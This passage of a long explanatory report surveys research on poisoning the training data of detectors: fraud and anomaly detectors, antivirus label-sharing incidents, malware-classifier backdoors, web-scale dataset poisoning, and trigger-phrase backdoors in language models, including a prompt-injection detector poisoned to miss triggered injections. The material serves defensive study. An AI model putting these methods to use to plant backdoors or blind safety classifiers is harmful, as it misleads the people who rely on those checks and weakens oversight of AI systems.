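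The limit assumes that the adversary always knows the detector's exact state, which makes the result cautious, since a real adversary would usually know less. Other assumptions favour the defender. One is that ordinary traffic does not drift, since a natural shift in the adversary's direction would add to the shift the adversary causes. The simple formula also assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point, even after the centre has moved. In reality, the detector would reject some ordinary points because they fall outside the displaced radius. Those points would no longer pull the centre back, so the adversary could move it much faster.

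Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a second version, in which the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state if its false positive rate exceeds a chosen value α. The limit then becomes:

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With a 5% share of the traffic and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. Raising the maximum false positive rate to 2.5% would allow 0.080 radii.

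### Fraud that becomes part of the customer's history

A bank's fraud detector learns from labels, many of which depend on its own earlier decisions. If it passes a fraudulent payment and nobody complains, the bank records the payment as legitimate. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), by Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan, tested what happens when criminals exploit this. The team used about 471,000 real transfers from an Italian bank and added artificial frauds because the data contained very few real ones.

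In the simulation, malware lets the criminal watch a victim's account and make payments from it. The criminal mimics the victim's spending by choosing similar amounts and times, and first tries each payment on a stand-in detector trained on older data from the same bank. If the stand-in flags the payment, the criminal lowers the amount. Payments that the bank's detector then accepts enter its training data as legitimate, and the criminal gradually takes more. If the bank's detector flags a payment, the bank freezes the account and the criminal loses access to that victim.

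The researchers simulated two months of attacks on 30 customers at a time, against six types of detector that the bank retrained every one or two weeks. Criminals who did not know the detector's design stole between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and how greedy they were. The detectors flagged fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after several payments had gone through. A criminal with an exact copy of the detector was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference overall.

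The accepted frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.04% of all transactions, far below the 1% poisoning rate in the SpamBayes experiments, so they may not have changed the general model much. But the detectors also compared each payment with the customer's own recent history, using features such as the total spent in the past week or the average payment in the past month. An accepted fraud immediately becomes part of that history, so the next, larger one looks less unusual even before the bank retrains the model. The study did not test a detector that was never retrained, so its results cannot separate the theft due to poisoning from the theft due to mimicry alone.

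Another reason the amounts are probably too high is that the simulation assumes only the detector can stop the fraud, so none of the victims notices the missing money and calls the bank. A theft of €388,000 from 30 people is about €13,000 each, which many customers would notice within two months.

### Teaching the detector about stealthy fraud

The researchers' defence is a form of adversarial training. The bank takes legitimate transfers and keeps their amounts and times, but changes details that a criminal could not easily copy, such as the receiving account and the internet connection. It runs these artificial frauds through the detector, adds the ones the detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrains. The table gives the amount stolen, in thousands of euros, averaged across the three levels of greed, when the bank retrained every two weeks.

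| Detector | Criminal knows nothing: before | After | Criminal knows everything: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning system | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Boosted decision trees | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |

The defence worked best with boosted decision trees, where it almost completely stopped criminals who lacked full knowledge. It did little for the active learning system, which combines a random forest with a second model that looks for anomalies. In one test of that system, the amount stolen rose by 32%. A criminal with full knowledge still escaped detection, but found fewer payments that would get through.

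Most of the improvement came from blocking the first fraud against each victim. When the first fraud succeeded, the thefts sometimes grew faster than they had without the defence. Paladini and colleagues conclude that by then the detector has been poisoned and is adapting to the criminal's behaviour.

The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. The detectors had been tuned to catch as much fraud as possible. Even before the defence, they flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, and only 12% to 21% of their alarms were real.

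Two existing defences hardly helped. One removes unusual examples before training, but these frauds resemble the victim's normal payments. The other, a standard form of adversarial training from image recognition, makes tiny mathematical changes to the features. It could be used only on the neural network, where it reduced theft by 4% to 6% in two settings and increased it by 13% in the third.

### Industrial plants, where gradual poisoning mostly failed

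Gradual poisoning works better in some settings than in others. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, tried it on detectors that monitor industrial plants. Each detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct normal behaviour well, so a large error suggests an attack. Operators retrain it on new readings that have not set off an alarm.

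The simulated adversary controls a sensor and wants to report something false, such as a low water level in a tank that is about to overflow. The adversary first feeds the detector readings that move gradually towards the false one. Kravchik and Shabtai gave the adversary complete knowledge of the detector and developed two methods for choosing the readings. On artificial data, both methods could hide attacks of only a few types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment plant, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten attacks they considered relevant.

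Physics probably explains much of this. The level in a tank depends on its pumps and valves, so a detector that has learned these relationships can flag a sensor reading that is inconsistent with the others. The autoencoder also processes overlapping time windows, so each false reading affects many reconstructions. A bank customer's next payment is much harder to predict from the previous ones, so a criminal can vary payments more without being detected.

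The adversary's limited access also helped the detector. The plant's controller received the same false readings as the detector, so the adversary could not deceive one without affecting the other. Kravchik and Shabtai cite another study in which the adversary could also alter the data sent to the detector separately. That adversary changed readings during the attack instead of poisoning the training, and concealed most of the attacks in the same dataset. The water plant result is therefore evidence about adversaries who control a sensor, and does not show that neural networks resist poisoning in general. Kravchik and Shabtai later continued this work with colleagues from the University of Cagliari in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022).

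### Drift alarms

Kloft and Laskov's rule of halting when false positives rise is an example of a drift alarm, which monitors the detector or its data for change and can stop the learning before a shift goes too far. An adversary then has to get past both the detector and the alarm. How well the alarm works depends on what it measures, how much data it has and what it compares that data with.

In their experiments, the detector normally flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, and the alarm went off at 0.5%. Among 500 ordinary requests, that means an average of 0.5 false positives at the normal rate and 2.5 at the alarm rate, which are hard to tell apart. An alarm that went off at three false positives would miss the higher rate more than half the time. Among 10,000 requests, the averages are 10 and 50, and the difference is obvious. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest storing new data, for example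 for 24 hours, and training on them only once there are enough to estimate the rate reliably.

The boiling frog attack increases traffic gradually to exploit detectors that compare each period with a recent one. If an alarm goes off only when a link's average traffic rises by more than 10% from the previous week, growth of 5% a week never triggers it. Comparing each week with a fixed reference week would trigger the alarm in the second week, when traffic is 10.25% above the reference. But legitimate growth of 2% a week would also trigger it in the fifth week, and the operator would then have to investigate and update the reference. The new reference would include any poisoning that the investigation missed.

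Stealthy bank fraud is harder still for an alarm to catch. The accepted frauds in the Milan study made up at most about four in 10,000 transactions and resembled the victims' own payments. They would barely alter the overall mix of features, so an alarm that monitors only that mix would miss them. Paladini and colleagues note that poisoning can be so slow that performance would fall noticeably only after many frauds over a long period. An alarm for each customer would be more sensitive, but people's spending changes for many innocent reasons, so a bank with 58,000 customers would have to investigate many false alarms.

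A bank could instead wait to train on new payments until their labels are reliable. On a busy website, holding data for a day is enough to estimate a false positive rate, but reliable fraud labels can take months. A bank that waited that long would be training on out-of-date spending habits. It would also have to keep unconfirmed payments out of each customer's recent history, or they would keep shifting that history while the model stayed fixed.

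## Shared antivirus verdicts: false labels that spread

Antivirus companies share their verdicts, so one company's mistake, or an adversary's trick, can affect many detectors at once. By contrast, when a bank records an undetected fraud as legitimate, the false label stays in that bank's data.

Much of this sharing goes through VirusTotal, a website that the Spanish security company Hispasec launched in 2004 and Google bought in 2012, according to *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018). VirusTotal describes the original idea as an exchange in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and see the verdicts of several antivirus engines, the programs that scan files for malware, while antivirus companies received new malware to study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry* reported that by 2016 the site was receiving about 1.2 million files a day and checking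 them with some 60 engines, and that companies were paying for access to the files and results.

The verdicts also serve as labels. People who build training datasets often label a file malicious if at least a set number of engines flag it. For the monotonic detector MalSets, that number was two.

### When several verdicts are worth only one

Counting how many engines flag a file works well if the engines make mistakes independently. Suppose each engine flags 90% of malware and 1% of harmless files, so a detection has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 1% of files are malicious, one detection raises the probability of malware to 48%, and detections by three independent engines raise it to 99.99%. But if the second and third engines only repeat the first one's verdict, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 48% even though the file has three detections.

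Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy one another's verdicts. Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, blamed this copying on cheap product tests that used hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could not examine so many files themselves, so they classified most of them by their source and other scanners' verdicts. A product that correctly passed a harmless file would then lose marks if its competitors had wrongly flagged the file.

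A German computer magazine had already shown the effect with a single harmless file. It created the file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the following days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky didn't report results for the other ten files, which would have shown how many harmless files those companies flagged without its false detections. It acknowledged that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag files with suspicious traits.

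The figure of 14 is also a maximum. The rival company ESET noted on WeLiveSecurity, in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. ESET also suspected that the false labels had spread beyond the original files. At least two products reportedly flagged a trivial program built with the same tools, perhaps because their makers had begun treating anything built that way as suspicious.

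The two companies disagreed about the demonstration but agreed on the underlying problem. In a joint Securelist post, *Cascading false positives*, researchers from both companies wrote that false positives could pass from one vendor to another and that Hispasec had never endorsed VirusTotal as a substitute for checking files.

Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). More than three years earlier, Dr.Web had sent a testing laboratory two harmless files that it had slightly modified, and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had not added a false detection of its own, so if the other companies were copying, they were copying one another's ordinary mistakes. Sharov's account is the only evidence for this test, and some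 of the later detections may have come from heuristics rather than copying.

Sharov's answer was for each company to analyse every file itself and check its detections against a large collection of known harmless programs. He admitted that no such collection could be complete and that Dr.Web sometimes made false detections too.

In these tests, the number of false detections grew over time, so a dataset builder who waited a week or a month before collecting labels would have ended up with more false ones.

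### Attacks on well-known software

Flagging the files in Kaspersky's test did no direct harm because nobody needed them. In 2012 and 2013, an unknown party used the same sharing arrangements to make antivirus products flag widely used programs.

In November 2012, Kaspersky's products wrongly flagged software from the game store Steam, the Russian internet company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging service QQ. The company's chief executive wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015) that someone had prepared for this over several months. Through VirusTotal and other channels, the company had received several dozen copies of the programs, slightly modified to include malicious code. Its systems recorded these copies as malware, then flagged the developers' later updates because they closely resembled the copies.

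Microsoft had a similar incident on 7 March 2013, when its antivirus software flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers before Microsoft corrected them, within eight hours. The day before, Microsoft's automated systems had received hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware.

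In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), the Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 modified harmless files that the attacker sent up to mid-April and about 2,000 junk files sent from the end of that month. Nobody had seen any of these files in ordinary use, yet many vendors created detections for them and passed the files on. Two of them ended up in the set that the laboratory AV-Test used to test antivirus products that August, so a product could have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

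Microsoft responded by asking for a statement of origin with each shared file, to make it harder to pass off a fabricated file as one found on a customer's computer. It also stopped its automated systems from giving credit for other vendors' detections, which made its labels more independent.

When VirusTotal tightened its terms in 2016, it wrote in *Maintaining a healthy community* that everyone who benefited from the service also had to contribute. It also told antivirus vendors not to copy one another's signatures without further scrutiny, and not to use its data automatically as the main reason for blocking a file.

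### The allegation against Kaspersky

The affected companies did not publicly identify the attacker. In August 2015, Reuters reported accusations against Kaspersky Lab by two anonymous former employees (iTnews carried the report as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They alleged that the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

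The former employees would not give a detailed account of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever conducting such a campaign. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public, and pointed out that it had itself been a victim of the 2012 attack. Two weeks later, Reuters asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

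The evidence that the attacks took place is much stronger than the evidence about who was responsible. Microsoft and Kaspersky both described attacks on their own systems, and AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that the company had received waves of bad files about four times a year for around four years. Batchelder did not want Microsoft's team to look for the attackers, and told Reuters that the priority was to fix a weakness that the whole industry shared because its systems relied on trust.

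### Harmless files that plant a backdoor

In these incidents, vendors had based their own detections on other companies' verdicts and files. Machine learning gave attackers another opening, because vendors needed tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train their detectors and got many of them from shared services. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested what an attacker could achieve by submitting only harmless files, which the engines would label correctly.

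The attack plants a backdoor. The submitted files all share a combination of properties that acts as a mark. A detector trained on them learns to associate the mark with harmless software, and the attacker later adds the mark to malware. The attacker creates this association, whereas the network in Cylance's antivirus product already associated a game's text with safety.

The researchers used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. They added the mark, which used only 8 of the 2,351 features, to 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training data. A detector built from boosted decision trees then caught less than 3% of marked malware, down from all of the same malware before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%.

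That attacker could set the features to any values found in harmless files, which is often impossible in a working program. The researchers' tool for modifying real files could reliably change only 17 features. Only 61% to 66% of the malware it successfully marked still worked as malware.

The table shows how much marked malware the detectors caught when the attacker could use only those 17 features. It compares a mark made of rare values with one copied from combinations of values found in real harmless software. The defence removes unusual files from the training data before training.

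| Detector and type of mark | Marked malware caught, no defence | Marked malware caught, with defence | Marked training files removed, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rare values | 59% | 99% | 6,000 |
| Decision trees, common combination | 83% | 84% | 204 |
| Neural network, rare values | 41% | Almost 100% | 6,000 |
| Neural network, common combination | 85% | 80% | 175 |

With these limits, the attacker had to choose between a strong mark that the defence could remove and a weaker one that it could not. The defence also discarded about 9,000 to 15,000 unmarked harmless files. It worked only when the researchers applied it to the 32 most important features. When they used all the features, it found about 1% of the marked files.

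A weaker attacker, who knew only a fifth of the training data and had no access to the detector, reduced detection of marked malware by about 11% after poisoning 1% of the training data and by about 40% after poisoning 4%.

Independent labels and analyst review would not stop this attack, because an analyst who examined any of the 6,000 files would correctly judge it harmless. Records of each file's source would be more useful, since they could show that thousands of files with the same unusual properties came from one place.

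### Disguised malware with the wrong label

False labels can do more damage with fewer files. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used automatic tools to disguise tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs. They then trained detectors on data that included some of the disguised files, and varied how many of those files were labeled "benign". This simulates a developer taking labels from another detector that the disguise sometimes fools.

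In the first of their two datasets, a detector trained without disguised files missed 26.1% of them. When the researchers added disguised files labelled "benign", amounting to 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary files was 99.6 out of 100 before and after, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

Training on the same kind of files with correct labels made the detectors harder to fool, as in the adversarial training described earlier. It generally still helped when 10% of the labels were wrong. At 20%, it made the detector easier to fool in the first dataset but still helped in the second, which was more varied. A developer who adds disguised malware to strengthen a detector therefore needs to know how often the labels are wrong.

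The jump to 92.8% probably overstates the danger. The first dataset contained just 17 malware families, with many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second dataset. In the second dataset, detectors missed 72.9% of the disguised files even before poisoning, so false labels could not raise the miss rate as much. The researchers also assigned the false labels themselves. When they submitted disguised files to VirusTotal, most of the leading antivirus products resisted the disguises fairly well, though some other engines were easy to fool. The researchers did not check whether the disguised programs still worked.

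Delayed labelling helps when antivirus engines do not yet detect new malware. EMBER2024, a newer version of the EMBER dataset, includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. A dataset builder who recorded the first verdict would have labelled them all "benign", but scanning them again later could have corrected the labels. The drawback of waiting is that the detector trains on older malware.

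### Bi-Iocane: getting the engines to supply false labels

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues showed how an adversary could make antivirus engines produce the false labels. Their method, Bi-Iocane, exploits the fact that antivirus engines still rely heavily on matching small patterns in a file, whereas machine-learning detectors usually combine evidence from the whole file.

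Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while leaving the file almost the same to a learned detector. If the detector trains on the altered file with the reversed label, it learns to misclassify the original. The adversary strengthens the effect by submitting many slightly different copies. Unlike the backdoor, this attack requires no change to the file the adversary wants misclassified.

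The attack can get malware accepted or a competitor's harmless program blocked. The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the learned detector. An earlier attack on Android detectors, AndroVenom, also obtained false labels from antivirus engines. Yang and colleagues note that AndroVenom could only make harmless apps look malicious and depended on hiding material in a part of the app that common detectors ignore.

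The researchers tested Bi-Iocane with 13 antivirus engines, eight learned detectors and 60 target files, 30 of them malicious. They started with about 241,000 Windows programs and used 70% of them for training. In one test, Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. In another, all 13 engines supplied them, and a file was labelled harmless only if no engine flagged it. The table shows the average share of targets that the eight detectors misclassified.

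| Altered files per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Misclassified, Defender labels | Misclassified, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 98% | 92% |

The highest success rate required poisoning only 0.06% of the training data for each target, but the altered files for all 60 targets together made up 3.71%. The poisoning hardly affected the detectors' performance on other files. Their average F1 fell by at most 0.15 points, from 97.43 to 97.28, and by at most 0.12 in the tests with 13 engines.

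Using 13 engines instead of one made the attack somewhat less effective. A program counted as malicious if any engine flagged it, so the adversary had to get altered malware past every engine but needed only one to flag an altered harmless program. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded against 97% of the malicious targets and 88% of the harmless ones. The researchers think the harmless programs were harder targets because each altered copy contained patterns for several engines, which made it less like the original.

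Six existing defences also helped only a little. With labels from 13 engines, the strongest defence still left 82% of the targets misclassified. Most of these defences search for unusual training files, but the altered files looked much like ordinary ones.

The study's main limitation is that it put the altered files directly into the training data. A real adversary can submit files to VirusTotal but cannot make anyone collect them. A dataset builder might take only a sample of the submissions, remove near-duplicates or exclude files from unknown sources, and any of these steps could leave too few altered files for the attack to work. The study also covered only Windows programs of up to 1 MB and only 13 engines, far fewer than the 70 on VirusTotal when Košťál and Jureček ran their tests.

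In a smaller test on VirusTotal itself, the researchers altered 30 harmless programs, and the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9. Dataset builders commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it, so the altered programs could receive false labels. Altering 30 malicious programs lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, but most dataset builders would still label such files malicious. The test therefore provides much stronger evidence for the attack on harmless software than for the attack that gets malware accepted.

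A stricter threshold would change both results. EMBER labels a file malicious only if at least 40 engines flag it. Under that rule, a typical altered harmless program would not be labelled malicious. A typical altered malicious program would lose its malicious label but would still have too many detections to count as harmless, which usually requires few or none. Discarding programs that fall between the two labels would avoid most of these false labels, but would also exclude new malware that only some engines recognise.

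A builder could have analysts examine these uncertain files instead of discarding them. Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks for files on which engines disagree, files close to the threshold and files whose labels suddenly change. Checking even 1% of the files VirusTotal received in 2016 would have meant 12,000 a day, so most would have to go to a sandbox instead of a person. A sandbox could show that an altered harmless program still behaves harmlessly. It might be less useful for altered malware, because the poisoned copies do not have to work, and a broken one may do nothing suspicious when it runs.

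The researchers also suggest grouping very similar files and limiting how many of them enter the training data, or how much weight they carry. The limit would have to be low, because five altered files per target were enough to get 56% of targets misclassified. It could also remove legitimate variety, since successive versions of the same program often differ very little.

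## Public web datasets: how few bad examples are enough

Antivirus companies get many of their files from a few shared services, while developers of text and image detectors often rely on the open web, where anyone can add or change material. Some train on a public dataset. Others take a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns from a huge number of web pages or images, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as safe and unsafe messages. Fine-tuning can work with a few hundred examples, but the detector inherits whatever the pretrained model learned, and the detector's developer can rarely examine the data used to train that model.

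### Expired domains and timed edits

Early poisoning research mostly assumed that an adversary could get bad examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do so.

Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright. Each user has to download the images from those addresses. Some addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose which images later users receive. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that an adversary could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000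 images.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without sending any images, to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack, and found none.

They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it to match images with text. Buying the domains for these images would have cost $1,000. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture in the way the researchers intended. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. This attack on a detector produced only false positives,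 and the researchers did not report trying to get an unsafe picture accepted.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because many training datasets use snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made on fixed dates. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but if someone vandalises an article just before it is copied, the snapshot keeps the bad text. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers doubt anyone could achieve these figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users.

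### What dataset maintainers changed

The maintainers of six image datasets, including LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash for each image after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Users can compute the hash of each image they download and discard any image whose hash doesn't match the published one. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

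The check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. One dataset from 2018 contained 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who applied the check would lose 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to exclude the few hundred that an adversary might have controlled by spending $60. A looser comparison would keep more images, but an adversary could design a poisoned image to pass it. Hashes also cannot show that an image was harmless when the maintainers first collected it.

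For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them. Another option was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report any change to the snapshots.

### The 250-document experiment

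Researchers had usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that was poisoned. One earlier study of language models assumed an adversary who controlled 0.1% of the data. At that rate, attacking a larger model would take far more poisoned text, because developers train larger models on more data.

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the training data. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These contained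 some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed at every size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

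The table shows how many documents an adversary would have needed if success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data. It uses the 0.1% from the earlier study and the 0.0035% that 250 documents represented in the smallest model's training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.0035% | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
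| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 830 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 2,900 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |

If the number of bad examples needed stays fixed as the dataset grows, developers cannot protect a model by adding more clean text. Collecting more text may help the adversary, since it brings in more pages that strangers can edit.

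The SpamBayes formula suggests why dilution might fail. If a word appears only in attack messages, its smoothed score depends only on how many of those messages there are. The score is 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after ten, however much other mail the filter has learned from. Similarly, ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it provides little evidence against what the model learns from the poisoned documents. This is only an analogy, because a neural network does not use the SpamBayes formula. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of additional clean data.

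The damage from attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, by contrast, depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a trigger. The loss of quality on clean text was roughly *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. An adversary who wants to make a detector worse at everything therefore has to supply more poisoned text as the dataset grows.

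Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the stage at which many developers turn a language model into a detector. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a curve they fitted to the results, 30 poisoned examples would succeed about 80% of the time in the smallest dataset and 76% in the largest. They caution that other curves might fit as well.

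### Getting 250 documents into the data

Buying domains works only if an adversary knows which addresses a dataset lists. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an adversary without that knowledge could achieve by posting comments on web pages.

Of about 182,000 pages in a large public web archive, 3.4% had comment sections. When the researchers simulated planting text in them, the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Then 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. The chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data was therefore:

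0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. The researchers estimate a total of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

Most of those attempts would be on pages without comments. An adversary who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 attempts. But the simulation replaced existing comments with the planted text, so it did not account for spam filters or moderators removing some of it. The same method showed that text in automated advertisements would almost never reach the training data, because the usual software does not collect it.

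### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The backdoor in the 250-document experiment made a model produce gibberish. The experiment did not involve a detector, where a backdoor would have to make the detector mislabel harmful items.

A detector's developer also trains the model further, which can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. Training the model to answer German questions in English worked much faster, and in one model 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, the researchers chose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did, and a developer who did not know would have no reason to include them.

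*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and followed the backdoors through several stages of later training. In one test, the backdoor still worked in 1.3% of cases in a model with 600 million parameters and 4.8% in one with 1.7 billion. Without the trigger, the models almost never showed the planted behaviour.

Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor if developers mix it with the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". After training, the classifier read other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

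In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier could attribute the label "7" to either. With the clean images, it could learn that those digits did not explain the label and attribute it to the patch instead. A developer who tests a suspicious batch on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless, even though it would create a backdoor once mixed with clean data.

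### Tests on detectors

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Lelle fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. This produced an adapter, a small file of adjustments that others can download and add to the same model.

The training data consisted of 546 ordinary examples and up to 50 poisoned ones, which were prompt injections that contained a trigger phrase and were labeled "benign". Ten poisoned examples had no effect. With 15, the detector missed 31% of injections that contained the trigger, and with 20 it missed 73%. With 25, it missed all 60 in the test, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 96%, the same as an unpoisoned detector's. A model with 7 billion parameters missed 58% of triggered injections after only five poisoned examples.

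In Lelle's scenario, the attacker trains the adapter and publishes it. But the experiment changed only the data, so the same 25 examples would probably have a similar effect if a stranger slipped them into an honest developer's dataset. Because the number of clean examples never changed, the experiment cannot show whether adding more would have weakened the poison's effect.

Other kinds of detector have similar weaknesses. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a safety classifier that learns from outsiders' submissions. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they made it flag up to 100% of the harmless inputs they targeted. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) tested detectors that distinguish a live face from a fake, such as a photograph. Detectors trained on poisoned data mistook fakes containing a trigger for live faces,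 although some detection methods were more vulnerable than others.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tested poisoned captions on models that match images with text. Success rose with the number of poisoned examples and levelled off at about 35 per target image.

### Checking a downloaded model

A hash can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released, but it can't be used to check the training data. Lelle therefore tested two ways to find a backdoor without seeing that data.

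The first was to add phrases to known prompt injections and look for any that made the detector miss the injections. This separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when the phrases included wording similar to the trigger. When they did not, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A different trigger was harder to find because the backdoor responded to a combination of several words instead of one rare term.

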